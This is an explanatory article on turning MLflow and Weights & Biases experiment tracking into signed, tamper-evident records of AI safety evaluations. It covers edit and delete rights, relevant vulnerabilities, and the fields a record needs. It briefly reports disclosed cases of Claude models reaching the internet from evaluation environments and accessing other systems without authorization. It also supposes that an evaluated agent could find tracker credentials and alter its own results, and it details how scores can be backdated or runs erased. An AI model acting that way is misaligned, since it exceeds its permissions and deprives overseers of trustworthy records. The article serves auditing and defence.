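# Turning machine-learning experiment tracking into verifiable safety records

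## What experiment trackers record and why outsiders want to rely on it

An experiment tracker is software that stores the settings, results and files of machine-learning runs. A run is one execution of training or evaluation code, together with everything the tracker stored about it. Teams adopted trackers so that, after training many slightly different models, they could find out which settings produced the best one. MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases, a commercial product, are among the best known.

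AI developers also use experiment trackers to store the results of safety evaluations, which test, for instance, whether a model will help a user break into a computer system. Auditors, governments and customers would like to rely on those results. But the people who run a tracker can usually change or delete its records, so an export from it proves little to a sceptic. Engineers can solve much of this problem with methods already used elsewhere in computing: short fingerprints of data, digital signatures, and histories that nobody can rewrite without leaving a trace.

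### From a line of code to a stored run

A researcher starts a run by adding a few lines to a script. In the basic pattern that MLflow documents, the script calls one function to start the run, another to log each parameter and a third to log each metric. A parameter is a setting fixed in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. A metric is a measured number, such as accuracy, that can have many values during a run. Researchers can also attach tags, which are free-text labels like "baseline", and artifacts, which are files such as model checkpoints, datasets or transcripts.

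Those functions belong to a client library that runs inside the researcher's own program. According to MLflow's *Architecture Overview*, a team setup places a tracking server between the library and the storage. This web service receives what the library sends and writes it to two places. Small structured facts go to a database, the "backend store", which MLflow's *Backend Stores* says holds the run's ID, start and end times, parameters, metrics and tags. Large files go to a separate artifact store, often cheap cloud storage such as Amazon S3. The storage is split because model weights are far too big for a database. As a result, anyone checking a run later has to check the database row and the files separately. Even long text may end up in the artifact store, since MLflow limits a parameter's value to 6,000 characters and some system prompts are longer.

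The server is optional. Someone working alone can have the library write directly to a local database, which MLflow creates by default as a single file in the current directory. A run recorded that way has the same protection as any other file on the computer. So an outsider who hears that a team "logs everything in MLflow" still knows very little about who could have changed the records.

Weights & Biases works in much the same way, with some differences in timing. According to Weights & Biases, the client library creates a local directory when a run starts, saves all logs and files there, and streams them to a server in the background. Until the upload catches up, the researcher's machine may hold the only copy of the latest data. At the end of the run the library waits for the upload to finish, and if the code crashed it marks the run as failed, according to Weights & Biases. This marking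 is useful because a history of safety evaluations ought to include the attempts that broke off. Customers can use the vendor's cloud, where a second company holds the data, or, as Weights & Biases notes, install the server on their own infrastructure, where the developer holds all of it.

How complete a run's record is depends partly on the researcher. Harvard's Kempner Institute tells its users that reproducing a run requires its settings, the exact version of the code, the data, the installed software, and the seeds, which are the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices. Weights & Biases captures much of this automatically, but researchers still have to supply items such as the dataset version and the seed themselves. A tracker also cannot independently check the values it receives. If a script computes an accuracy of 0.79 but logs 0.97, the tracker records 0.97 and the run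 still appears valid.

### Training runs and safety evaluations

A training run uses data and code to produce a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. A safety evaluation runs a set of test cases on an existing checkpoint and scores the answers, producing a number and the transcripts it is based on. Companies use the results of gating evaluations to decide whether a model may be trained further, used internally or released. Someone under deadline pressure would have the most reason to make these results look better than they are.

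The two kinds of run also call for different evidence. To interpret a claim that a model refused 97% of harmful requests, a reader needs to know which checkpoint was tested, which requests the evaluators used, what instructions and tools the model had, and how its responses were scored. Counting a response as a refusal when it gives a warning and then answers the request in full can produce a much higher refusal rate from the same transcripts.

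Evaluation frameworks already keep most of this. Inspect AI, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks an evaluation into tasks, each with a dataset of samples (the test cases), a solver (the procedure that gets answers out of the model, perhaps with tools) and a scorer. Inspect writes its own log file as the evaluation runs. These logs are thorough but awkward to work with. Sinha complains in *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow* that finding out why a sample failed means opening the file and reading through messages, tool calls and scoring events by hand, and that comparing two evaluations side by side is even harder.

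Sinha, who works at the software company Databricks, built a package called inspect-mlflow to send the same information to MLflow. It does this through "hooks", pieces of code that run whenever a given event occurs during an Inspect evaluation. For each evaluation, the package creates a parent run in MLflow, with a child run for each task. It records the model's name, the dataset, the solver's configuration and the generation settings as parameters of the child run, and each sample's score as a metric. When the task ends, it stores tables of per-sample results and the full Inspect log as artifacts.

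In Sinha's toy example, a model has a calculator tool and must work out 47 × 89 and 1024 / 16. MLflow records this as one parent run and one child run, with a score for each of the two samples. If the researcher also turns on tracing, MLflow records every model call and calculator call as a separate entry with its inputs and outputs. An auditor could then check, step by step, how the model reached 4183 for the first problem.

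None of this requires changes to the evaluation code. The researcher installs the package and sets two environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. The drawback is that the same command on a machine without the package produces an Inspect log but no record in MLflow.

The events defined in the inspect-mlflow documentation can also mislead anyone counting attempts. The sample-start event fires once, even if the sample crashes and Inspect retries it. The sample-end event fires only when the sample has succeeded or run out of retries. A test case that crashed twice and passed on the third try therefore produces the same pair of events as one that passed at once, and only the full log can show the crashes. By contrast, Inspect treats each call to its evaluation or retry function as a separate run, so a single evaluation that needed retrying can appear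 as several runs. The model-usage event does not fire when Inspect reuses a cached answer, so token counts may not cover every answer scored. These choices are sensible for a debugging tool and become a problem only when somebody treats the tracker as a complete history.

### Which developers use which trackers

On December 3, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to acquire neptune.ai, the maker of the experiment tracker Neptune, whose hosted service has since closed. The two companies had already worked together on tools that let researchers compare thousands of runs and analyze metrics across a model's layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company planned to integrate the tools "deep into our training stack". The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI tracks training on a large scale, but it does not mention safety evaluations.

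Vendors' customer lists are less reliable than a developer's own statement. A logo on a vendor's website may reflect one team's subscription or a lapsed contract, and it rarely shows whether the company uses the product for its gating evaluations. These lists are even less informative for MLflow, which is open-source, because any company can run it without telling anyone.

### Why a published figure is not enough

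People can check a claim about how an ordinary program was made by rebuilding it from the source code and seeing whether the result is identical. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this fails for trained models because training involves random processes, so nobody can expect a repeat run to produce the same weights bit for bit. A fingerprint of a checkpoint can show that two people hold the same file, but not that the file came from the training procedure the developer describes.

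The amount of software involved makes the problem worse. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects of the kind that AI companies use in production. With every dependency included, the stack came to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A change in any of these could in principle affect a result. A record made during training is therefore about the best evidence there can be of how a model was trained, but Cesarano and Monperrus find that current tools record the lineage of models only partially.

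Evaluations are easier to repeat. Given the same checkpoint, test cases and scorer, a second team should get a similar score, allowing for randomness in the model's answers. But outsiders seldom have the checkpoint. They may have access to a product with the same name, but the model behind it can change. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a widely known benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers had no way to go back to the earlier version. Someone who tests the public product in June may be testing a different model from the one that produced the developer's figures in March, and without the record of that evaluation, they have only the figures to rely on.

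Some jurisdictions already have record-keeping laws for AI developers, but the most immediate demand comes from a voluntary agreement in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

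The first layer includes a promise that models will not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino reports that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other parties' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor checking the promise would naturally look at the logs of those evaluations, which the developers hold.

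In December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably test against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism.

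The accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the point seems right. Desai adds that an evaluator needs access to sufficient evidence. The commitments, as reported, do not specify which records a company must keep, for how long, or whether an auditor sees raw logs or a summary that the company has prepared.

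That gap matters more each month. An auditor who starts work in January will want to see evaluations from the previous autumn, and will get whatever the tracker holds by then. If the company begins signing its records in January, it can protect them from then on, but the auditor can't use the new signatures to tell whether someone edited an October result in November.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

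A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Suppose a safety record is a file containing only one digit, the number of test cases that a model failed. If the digit is 2, the SHA-256 hash begins d4735e3a. If somebody changes the digit to 1, the hash begins 6b86b273. An auditor who noted the first hash in October can tell in December that the file has changed, without having kept a copy. A hash stored next to the file doesn't offer this protection, because whoever edits the file can also replace the hash with a new one.

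A digital signature is a value computed from data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the data and whether the data has changed since. Suppose the evaluation system signs a record containing the digit 2, and the tracker's administrator does not have the private key. The administrator can still change the 2 to a 1 but cannot produce a signature that fits the new version, so anyone who checks the signature will notice the change. A valid signature does not show that the signed number is correct. Whoever holds the private key can also run the evaluation again, sign the better result and throw the first record away.

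An append-only log lets people add entries and makes it detectable if anyone removes or changes an old one. In the simplest design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records a first attempt with 2 failures, and entry 2 records a second attempt with 1 failure, along with the hash of entry 1. If a developer deletes entry 1, entry 2 will refer to an entry that no longer exists. To hide the deletion, the developer has to rebuild entry 2, which changes its hash, and then rebuild every later entry for the same reason. A computer can do this in seconds, but the final hash will change, so an outsider who copied down the earlier one can detect the rewrite. If no outsider has a copy, the rewrite goes undetected. An attempt that was never logged also leaves no gap to detect.

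All of these tools depend on cryptography, where AI companies have recently made discoveries. The Jerusalem Post reports that the government assesses that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which officials and the companies repeated at their December meeting.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has publicly described a signed history of its safety evaluations. OpenAI's statement about Neptune does not mention one, and the reported commitments under the accord do not require one. A developer could have built such a system privately or described it somewhere less prominent. But an outsider who reads a safety figure today has no good reason to assume that a signed history supports it.

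## What can be changed or deleted in MLflow and Weights & Biases

Users of MLflow and Weights & Biases can change or delete most of what the tools store. Some edits erase the old value, while others leave it where an auditor can find it. Both tools also use soft deletion, which hides a record but keeps its data for a while so someone can restore it.

The table below shows what each tool allows as it ships. "Editors" are users with permission to change a run. MLflow enforces that permission only if the team has turned on logins. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the server can do everything an editor can and also delete runs. Weights & Biases calls parameters "config" and groups runs into projects rather than experiments.

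| Object | MLflow | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Nobody can overwrite them through the tool. They disappear and return with their run. | Editors can overwrite them, even after the run ends. They disappear and return with their run. |
| Metrics | Editors can add a newer value but cannot erase the old one. | Editors can change headline values and log more after the run ends. |
| Tags | Editors can overwrite or delete them. There is no restore function for a single tag. | Editors can change them after the run ends. |
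| Artifacts | A new upload to the same path normally replaces the file. Garbage collection removes the files of deleted runs for good. | A changed file becomes a new version. Users can restore deleted artifacts for 7 days by default, but not those they deleted together with a run. |
| Runs | Editors can change the name, status and end time. Users with delete rights can delete and restore a run. Anyone with the database address and password can remove a deleted run for good. | Editors can change the name and notes. The run's creator or a team admin can delete it. Users can restore it for 7 days. |
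| Experiments or projects | Editors can rename an experiment. Users with delete rights can delete and restore it. Garbage collection removes it for good. | Team admins can delete a project. The audit log has an action for deleting one but none for restoring it. |

### How a result can change after the run

MLflow's *REST API* describes what scripts can change on the server. Parameters have the strongest protection, because the server returns an error if a script tries to log a different value for an existing one. Editors can change or delete tags long after a run has finished, so a checkpoint's hash is easiest to alter if a team records it as a tag.

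MLflow keeps every value logged for a metric, but when a program requests the run, the server returns only the value with the latest timestamp. Suppose an evaluation in March logs a refusal rate of 0.91, and in April somebody logs 0.97 to the same run. The server returns 0.97, and an auditor has to request the metric's full history to see the 0.91.

Even the history can mislead, because whoever logs a value supplies its timestamp. If two values share the latest timestamp, MLflow returns the higher one. Someone could log 0.97 in April with the March timestamp, and a reader couldn't tell from the timestamps that it was logged a month after the other value. Editors can also change a run's status and end time, so they can mark a failed run as finished.

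Weights & Biases gives settings less protection. Weights & Biases' *How do I update run config, tags, and notes* explains that users can edit a run's config, name, tags and notes after it finishes. Each run has a "summary" of its headline results. A forum answer in *Updating run summary parameters after finish/sync* gives code for adding a value to a finished run's summary, and the same code should replace an existing value. Users can also resume a finished run and log more results to it, according to Weights & Biases' *How can I log additional metrics after a run completes?*.

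There are good reasons to allow these changes. The person who asked the forum question had forgotten to log a value in some older experiments and wanted to group them in a chart. Researchers often fix labels and add missing scores, and they would be annoyed by a tool that prevented it. But an auditor who sees only the final value cannot distinguish these corrections from an edit that turned a fail into a pass.

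### Transcripts and other files

MLflow's overwriting rules cover parameters, metrics and tags, but not artifacts. In ordinary cloud storage, uploading a file to an occupied path replaces the existing file unless the team has turned on versioning. Transcripts behind a safety score, when stored as artifacts, may therefore have less protection than a parameter such as the learning rate.

Weights & Biases does better here. Its *SDK v(0.19.11)* describes an artifact as a building block for "dataset and model versioning". If a researcher edits a transcript and logs it again under the same name, the tool creates a second version and keeps the first. Each version has its own digest.

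The protection lasts until someone deletes a version. The tool then marks that version for deletion, and a regular garbage-collection process removes any files that no neighbouring version uses, according to Weights & Biases' *Delete an artifact*. Teams can also schedule deletions in advance, so a missing transcript may just have expired.

Weights & Biases' *Artifact data privacy and compliance* says users have 7 days by default to restore a deleted artifact. But its *Delete runs* page warns that artifacts deleted together with a run are permanently lost, even if someone later restores the run. A team that stored transcripts as artifacts could therefore recover a run and its score but not the transcripts that support the score.

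Some teams keep sensitive files in their own storage and store only references to them in the tracker. Weights & Biases then stores metadata about the files and never receives their contents. Anyone who controls the team's storage can delete the files without using the tracker.

### Deleting a run

When a user deletes a run in MLflow, the server marks it as deleted and leaves it out of default searches and any exports based on them. An auditor can ask for deleted runs as well. The open-source version sets no deadline for restoring runs, so a deleted run remains recoverable until someone runs the garbage-collection command, `mlflow gc`.

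That command erases the run's parameters, metrics, tags and files. According to MLflow's *Command-Line Interface*, the command takes the database's address and does not check whether anyone has pinned the run or registered a model from it. So a company could still be serving a model to customers after an engineer has erased the run that produced it.

The command may also erase more than its user intended. A developer who blogs as claudia reports that it erased everything in the deleted state, even when told to erase only particular runs. If that is right, an engineer clearing out three test runs could also erase a safety evaluation that a colleague had deleted by mistake and meant to restore. The same developer found that the command leaves the runs' files in cloud storage unless the user also supplies the server's address, so an investigator might find transcripts from a run that is no longer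 in the database.

Hosted versions have different limits. Azure Databricks, a cloud platform that includes MLflow, keeps deleted runs for 30 days, according to Microsoft's *View training results with MLflow runs*. A single request can delete up to 10,000 runs created before a chosen time, according to Databricks' *Delete Runs*.

According to Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs?*, users can restore a deleted run through the app within 7 days. The tool never lets anyone reuse a run's ID, even after deletion, so an auditor who recorded the ID can at least be confident that nobody has used the tool to create a new run under it.

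### Who could make the change and who would notice

Researchers can often delete their own bad results through the normal interface. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes a login system that administrators have to switch on. Once it is running, users can read everything by default but need further permission to edit or delete. The person who creates an experiment automatically gets full rights over it, including deletion. In Weights & Biases, ordinary team members can delete only the runs they created, according to the company's *Introducing Custom Roles for W&B Teams*. That rule protects colleagues' work but does little for an auditor, because the person with the most to gain from hiding a run is usually the one who started it.

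From version 3.17, an MLflow administrator can give researchers permission to edit all runs but not delete them, and this setting overrides the broader rights they hold over experiments they created. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* sets out the order in which the server applies these permissions. However, a researcher with full rights over an experiment can still delete the whole experiment, including its runs. A team can prevent this by having only administrators create experiments.

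Administrators are harder to restrict than other users. MLflow's platform administrators bypass every permission check, and a server administrator can turn off logins by restarting the server without the option that enables them. Team admins in Weights & Biases can modify every project and delete runs, projects and artifacts.

Someone with direct access to the tracker's database can change or delete records without an account on the tracker. *How Do You "Permanently" Delete An Experiment In Mlflow?* reproduces a programmer's list of database commands for clearing out deleted experiments, table by table. The same access would let someone change a metric from 0.91 to 0.97. That edit would leave no earlier value in the history, whereas logging a new value through MLflow keeps the old one.

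An audit log, which lists who did what and when, would expose only some of these people. MLflow's documentation of logins and roles describes no audit log, so a team running the open-source version would have to piece events together from web-server and database logs, if it kept them. Azure Databricks provides an audit log to customers on its Premium plan. The log covers events related to MLflow experiments, according to Microsoft, whose *Diagnostic log reference* states that Databricks keeps its own copy for up to a year. A separate table records when a user soft-deleted an experiment, according to Databricks.

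The Weights & Biases audit log records when users update, delete or restore runs, create or delete artifacts, and delete projects. According to Weights & Biases' *Track user activity with audit logs*, an entry can include the user's email address and IP address, the time, the project and, for artifacts, the digest. A transcript's digest can therefore remain in the log after someone deletes the transcript, and an auditor could check a colleague's copy against it.

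Entries about runs contain much less. The list has no field for a run's ID or name, or for the old and new values. An auditor could learn who updated a run, in which project and when, but not which run it was or whether the change fixed a typo or raised a score. The log also has no action for creating a run, so an auditor can't use it to count how many times a team attempted an evaluation.

Customers with a dedicated cloud or their own installation can access the audit log, while those on the shared cloud need an Enterprise plan. On the shared cloud, one request returns at most 7 days of entries, and Weights & Biases collects no audit logs for public projects. It recommends that customers who need to keep logs for a set period copy them to long-term storage.

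An administrator's deletion should appear in this log, like a researcher's. But on a self-managed installation, the tool copies the log every ten minutes to a storage bucket that the customer controls, and an administrator of that bucket may be able to delete it. For customers covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Weights & Biases requires that nobody inside or outside the company be able to alter the logs for at least six years. The customer has to set up that protection, for example with write-once storage. An AI developer could protect the logs of its safety evaluations in the same way.

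A change made directly in the database would probably not appear in the log, because it bypasses the application that writes the entries. The vendor's shared cloud reduces this risk, since the developer's engineers presumably cannot edit that database directly. Outsiders then also have to trust the vendor's staff, who have less reason to inflate the developer's safety scores.

### What the built-in controls do well

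These controls already prevent most accidental loss for an honest team. If a researcher deletes the wrong run, a colleague can usually restore it. If a script tries to log a second learning rate, MLflow returns an error. If someone uploads a bad file to Weights & Biases, the previous version is still there, and the audit log shows whom to ask.

The controls also cost little, since they come with the software or the plan. A team that runs MLflow without logins would probably gain more from turning them on than from starting a project to sign its records. The controls make cheating riskier too, because a dishonest researcher without administrator rights has to act under their own name and could be identified if someone checks.

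Permissions are a weak safeguard for an outside auditor because the developer appoints the administrators. They can protect records from a careless employee, but the auditor may need protection from the developer's own decision to change or delete records.

### AI agents with delete rights

Researchers increasingly let AI agents handle routine work in their trackers. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to AI models. MLflow ships its own server for this protocol, which gives assistants access to traces of a model's calls. The tool directory Glama lists *mlflow_runs_delete*, a tool from another developer that lets an agent delete a run by its ID, and labels it "destructive".

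PolicyLayer's *delete_run* rates a similar tool as a critical risk and warns that "there is no undo". The page also promotes controls for such tools. Its warning goes too far, because according to the tool's own description, users can recover the run through MLflow. The risk is greater if the agent can also run commands on a machine that holds the database password. It could then delete a run and start garbage collection, perhaps because someone had asked it to free disk space.

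An agent that uses a researcher's credentials has all of that researcher's rights, and its actions appear under the researcher's name. MLflow reads the username and password from environment variables or an unencrypted file in the user's home folder, and a coding agent running under the same account can normally read both. Teams can reduce the problem by giving each agent its own account without delete rights.

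In a safety evaluation, the model under test may be an agent that can run commands. If it runs on the same machine as the evaluation script, without a sandbox to isolate it, it could find the tracker's password and alter its own results.

### Flaws in MLflow's access controls

Permissions help only if the server enforces them, and in 2026 security databases published several cases in which MLflow did not. *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the case most relevant to evaluation files. The server failed to check permissions on one upload route, so attackers could overwrite other users' artifacts. MLflow's developers fixed this in version 3.10.0.

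A second flaw affected the record of which data a run used. From version 3.13.0 until 3.15.0, any logged-in user could add dataset records to someone else's run, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-69146* (2026). The server blocked the same user from adding a metric, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package*. The developers had left one function off the list of functions that needed a permission check.

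Other flaws affected traces and the assessments attached to them. In MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier, people who had not logged in could insert false trace data into experiments on some servers, according to *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2657* (2026) describes how users with no permission on an experiment could read its traces and add assessments to them. MLflow's login system also comes with a default administrator password, which Red Hat's *Bug 2441514 (CVE-2026-2635)* (2026) tracks as a vulnerability.

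Anyone with an ordinary account could exploit several of these flaws, and every researcher on the team has one. Many teams keep their tracker on a private network, which makes it harder for outsiders to reach but does not stop those researchers. An auditor should therefore ask which version of MLflow the server was running on the day of the evaluation, because a later update does not show that nobody altered a file before it.

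### When the vendor closes

A company can also lose its experiment history through no action of its own staff if its tracking vendor shuts down. After agreeing to be acquired by OpenAI, Neptune gave customers of its hosted service three months to export their data. Neptune (2025) said it would switch off the service at 10 a.m. Pacific time on March 5, 2026, and irreversibly delete any remaining data. It also promised not to transfer customers' content to OpenAI, so customers could not count on OpenAI having a copy.

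Three months is reasonable notice for a team that uses its tracker every day, but it is less helpful if the evaluation finished a year earlier and the people who ran it have moved on. Customers with their own installations kept their databases, but Neptune planned to withdraw the software packages three days after the shutdown. Anyone who had not saved a copy of the packages might later struggle to open an old database.

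Customers who exported their records in time now have them as editable files on their own computers, and the originals that an auditor could have compared them with no longer exist. Neptune published examples of how to leave selected fields out of an export, which helps customers with too much data, so an auditor can't infer anything from a missing field. If a customer had given an outsider a hash of each evaluation record in 2025, the outsider could still check the exported copy today, provided the export preserved the record byte for byte.

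## Deciding what a signed evaluation record must contain

A signature protects only what is in the record. If a team signs a file that contains only "score: 36%", an outsider can confirm that nobody has changed the figure, but can't tell which model was tested, what the test was or how many times the team ran it. A team therefore has to agree on a fixed set of fields before it signs anything.

### An invented example

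Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its new model is dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. It has a test of 100 hacking tasks, each scored as solved or failed. On Friday, November 6, 2026, the developer writes down its plan to treat the model as dangerous if it solves at least 40% of the tasks, and in that case to hold back its release until engineers have added safeguards.

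The following week, the team attempts the evaluation seven times.

| Attempt | Date | What happened | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 9 | Crashed after 12 tasks | No final score |
| 2 | November 9 | Finished | 31 of 100 |
| 3 | November 10 | An engineer stopped it after 20 tasks because the model had the wrong tools | No final score |
| 4 | November 10 | Finished | 38 of 100 |
| 5 | November 11 | Finished | 44 of 100 |
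| 6 | November 11 | Crashed after 57 tasks | No final score |
| 7 | November 12 | Finished | 36 of 100 |

The developer then publishes a safety report, which states that the model solved 36% of the tasks and that the danger threshold is 40%. Both statements are true. Four different scores are not suspicious in themselves, because models' answers vary from run to run, but the report's readers cannot know that the other three scores exist.

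### Registering the plan before the first attempt

The team should sign the plan as a separate record before the first attempt begins. Once people have seen a result, they can easily persuade themselves that they had always meant to measure success in the way that suits it. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

If the threshold is in a separate plan, signed on November 6, each attempt's record can include the plan's hash, and an auditor can see which threshold applied. If the threshold were in each attempt's record instead, the team could change it after seeing results, because it writes those records as it goes along. By attempt 6, the team has already seen a score of 44%. If somebody then raised the threshold to 45%, the signature on the sixth record would still be valid.

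A separate plan is also useful if no attempts follow, because an auditor would otherwise have no reason to ask about the evaluation. An auditor who finds a signed plan for a bioweapons evaluation but no attempts under it can ask whether the team cancelled the evaluation or failed to record it.

Besides the threshold, the plan should fix the checkpoint, tasks, tools, token budget and grader. It should also state how many attempts the team intends to make, what would justify discarding one, and how to get a single result from several scores. The invented plan leaves out that last rule, which matters because the average of the four scores is below the threshold and the highest is above it.

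If a plan has to change, perhaps because one of the tasks turns out to be impossible, the team can sign an amended plan that contains the old plan's hash and the reason for the change. The old plan stays in the history.

A team could get around a registered plan by running all 100 tasks in private, seeing a score of 38%, and then registering a plan with a threshold of 40%. The signed plan shows only that the team set the threshold before the recorded attempts. To find any unrecorded attempts, somebody has to compare the records with other traces of activity, such as the logs of the system that schedules jobs on the company's computers.

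### The fields in each attempt's record

Each evaluation attempt needs a record, whether or not it finished. A hash of the model checkpoint comes first because it identifies the model the team tested. A name can't do this reliably, since people often reuse names like "latest" for newer checkpoints. A large model's weights usually fill many files, so the team can hash each file, list the hashes and hash the list. Companies often compress a model before offering it to customers. The compressed copy has a different hash, so an auditor needs either a separate evaluation of that copy or a signed statement linking it to the original.

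The record should include the system prompt and the list of tools so that a reader can see what instructions the model had and what it could do. In the example, the plan gives the model a command line and a network scanner, but attempt 3 started without the scanner. If nobody had noticed, the model might have scored low because the tool was missing. The record should also include whether the model could reach the internet, given the incidents that Anthropic and others have disclosed.

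The versions of the evaluation code and dataset identify the test. For code, teams normally use a commit ID, which version-control software such as Git assigns to each saved state of a project. The ID doesn't cover uncommitted edits, so the record should state whether there were any. The dataset needs its own hash, because someone could swap the ten hardest tasks for easier ones without changing the dataset's name.

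The sampling settings and the token budget affect what a model can achieve in an evaluation. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the number of attempts allowed at each task. The budget limits how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model can produce. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a break-in fails the task, so a small budget can make a dangerous model look safe.

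The grader decides whether each answer counts as a success. In many hacking tasks, the grader is a short program that checks whether the model found a hidden piece of text. In other evaluations, a second AI model scores the answers. The record must then also include that model's version and instructions, because a new grader can change the score even if the tested model is the same. If people do the grading, the record should include their instructions and any scores they overruled.

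A signed record cannot include the total number of attempts, because the team signs it before knowing how many more will follow. Each record can contain only its own place in the sequence, so the auditor has to count the records under the plan to get the total. The recording system should assign these numbers, because a researcher who assigned them could discard attempt 5 and give its number to the next attempt. The record should separately count any retries of individual tasks within the attempt.

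Raw transcripts show what the model did, and an auditor can use them to check the grading. They may reveal that the model refused to try some tasks, in which case the score understates what it could do. The transcripts are too large for the record, so it contains their hashes instead. Hashing each transcript separately lets an auditor read five out of 100 and check that they are genuine without receiving the other 95, some of which may contain working instructions for an attack.

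The record should give the number of tasks the model solved and the number the team counted, not just a percentage score. Suppose that in attempt 7, the model ran out of time on ten of the tasks it failed. If the team left those ten out, the model would have solved 36 of 90 tasks instead of 36 of 100, and its score would rise from 36% to exactly 40%, which meets the danger threshold.

The record should also name the person or agent responsible, so that an auditor knows whom to question. The signature may not identify them, because the private key will often belong to an automated service. If an AI agent started the attempt, the record must include the agent's account and the name of the person who authorized it.

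Start and end times let an auditor put the attempts in order and compare them with other logs. These times should come from the recording system's clock rather than from the researcher's own script, which is where MLflow gets its metrics.

The last field, the outcome, records whether the attempt finished, crashed or was stopped by a person, and why. A crashed attempt has no final score, and the record should state this so that nobody takes the missing score for an export error. Crashes are worth recording because "it crashed" is a convenient explanation for an attempt that was going badly. If attempt 6 had already solved 30 of its 57 tasks, an auditor would want to examine closely why it stopped.

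If a team later decides that an attempt was invalid, it should sign a separate note that refers to the attempt and gives the reason, the date and the name of whoever made the decision. Editing the original record would hide whether that person had already seen the score.

### One attempt written out

The record of attempt 5 might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
record type:    evaluation attempt
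plan:           sha256 7c1e...
attempt:        5
checkpoint:     sha256 a94f...
system prompt:  sha256 03bd...
tools:          command line 2.1, network scanner 1.4, no internet
code:           commit 5e2a91c, no uncommitted edits
dataset:        sha256 e610..., 100 tasks
sampling:       temperature 1.0, 1 try per task
token budget:   500,000 per task
grader:         hidden-text checker 3.0 (program)
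task retries:   0
transcripts:    sha256 b27d... (list of 100 hashes)
score:          44 solved, 100 counted
responsible:    agent eval-runner-2, authorized by R. Lind
started:        2026-11-11 09:02:14 UTC
ended:          2026-11-11 15:47:50 UTC
outcome:        finished
```

The record has no field for whether the model passed. An auditor can work that out from the score and the plan, and leaving the field out keeps the developer's interpretation separate from the facts.

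The record also contains nothing especially secret. The system prompt and transcripts appear only as hashes, so the developer could show the record to an auditor before deciding who may read the files. Someone still has to keep the files, because the 100 transcripts can't be recovered from their hash if they are deleted. At the full token budget, the transcripts could contain 50 million tokens, so they account for nearly all of the storage cost.

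### What trackers leave out by default

The inspect-mlflow package already covers several of these fields, from the dataset to the transcripts. But it records the model's name and not a hash of its weights, and it has no link to a plan. It also doesn't number the attempts, so MLflow would show all seven as separate runs, and the team would have to work out which ones belong together. The tracker can mark a run as failed, but nobody has to explain why an engineer stopped it or say whether an AI agent started it.

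Researchers can add most of the missing fields with a few lines of code. In MLflow, they should log short values such as hashes as parameters rather than tags, which are easier to edit. A long system prompt may exceed the parameter length limit, but its hash will fit.

As soon as the attempt ends, the team should also sign a copy of the fields the tracker already holds, such as the run's status, so that an auditor can detect a later edit.

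### Standard formats for provenance

Provenance is the history of where something came from and what happened to it. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing provenance, has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a checkpoint, a dataset or a transcript. An activity is something that happens, such as attempt 5. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears responsibility. A PROV description of attempt 5 would state that the activity used the checkpoint and the dataset, generated the transcripts, and was associated with R. Lind and the agent eval-runner-2.

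Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, argue that MLflow and Weights & Biases are not built to hold some kinds of provenance, such as the steps used to clean data. They used yProv4ML, a Python library that produces records in the PROV format. Much as in MLflow, a researcher calls one function to start a run, another to log each dataset and a third to end the run. The library then writes a structured text file and can draw a graph of how the recorded items connect.

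Vonderhaar and colleagues tested whether the saved information was sufficient by using it to rebuild a simple statistical model. They followed the recorded steps in Microsoft Excel and got the same formula as the original code. This shows what a good record is for, but it was a very easy case. The model was a straight line fitted to data points, so anyone who follows the same steps will get the same line, whereas repeating the steps for a large language model doesn't guarantee the same result.

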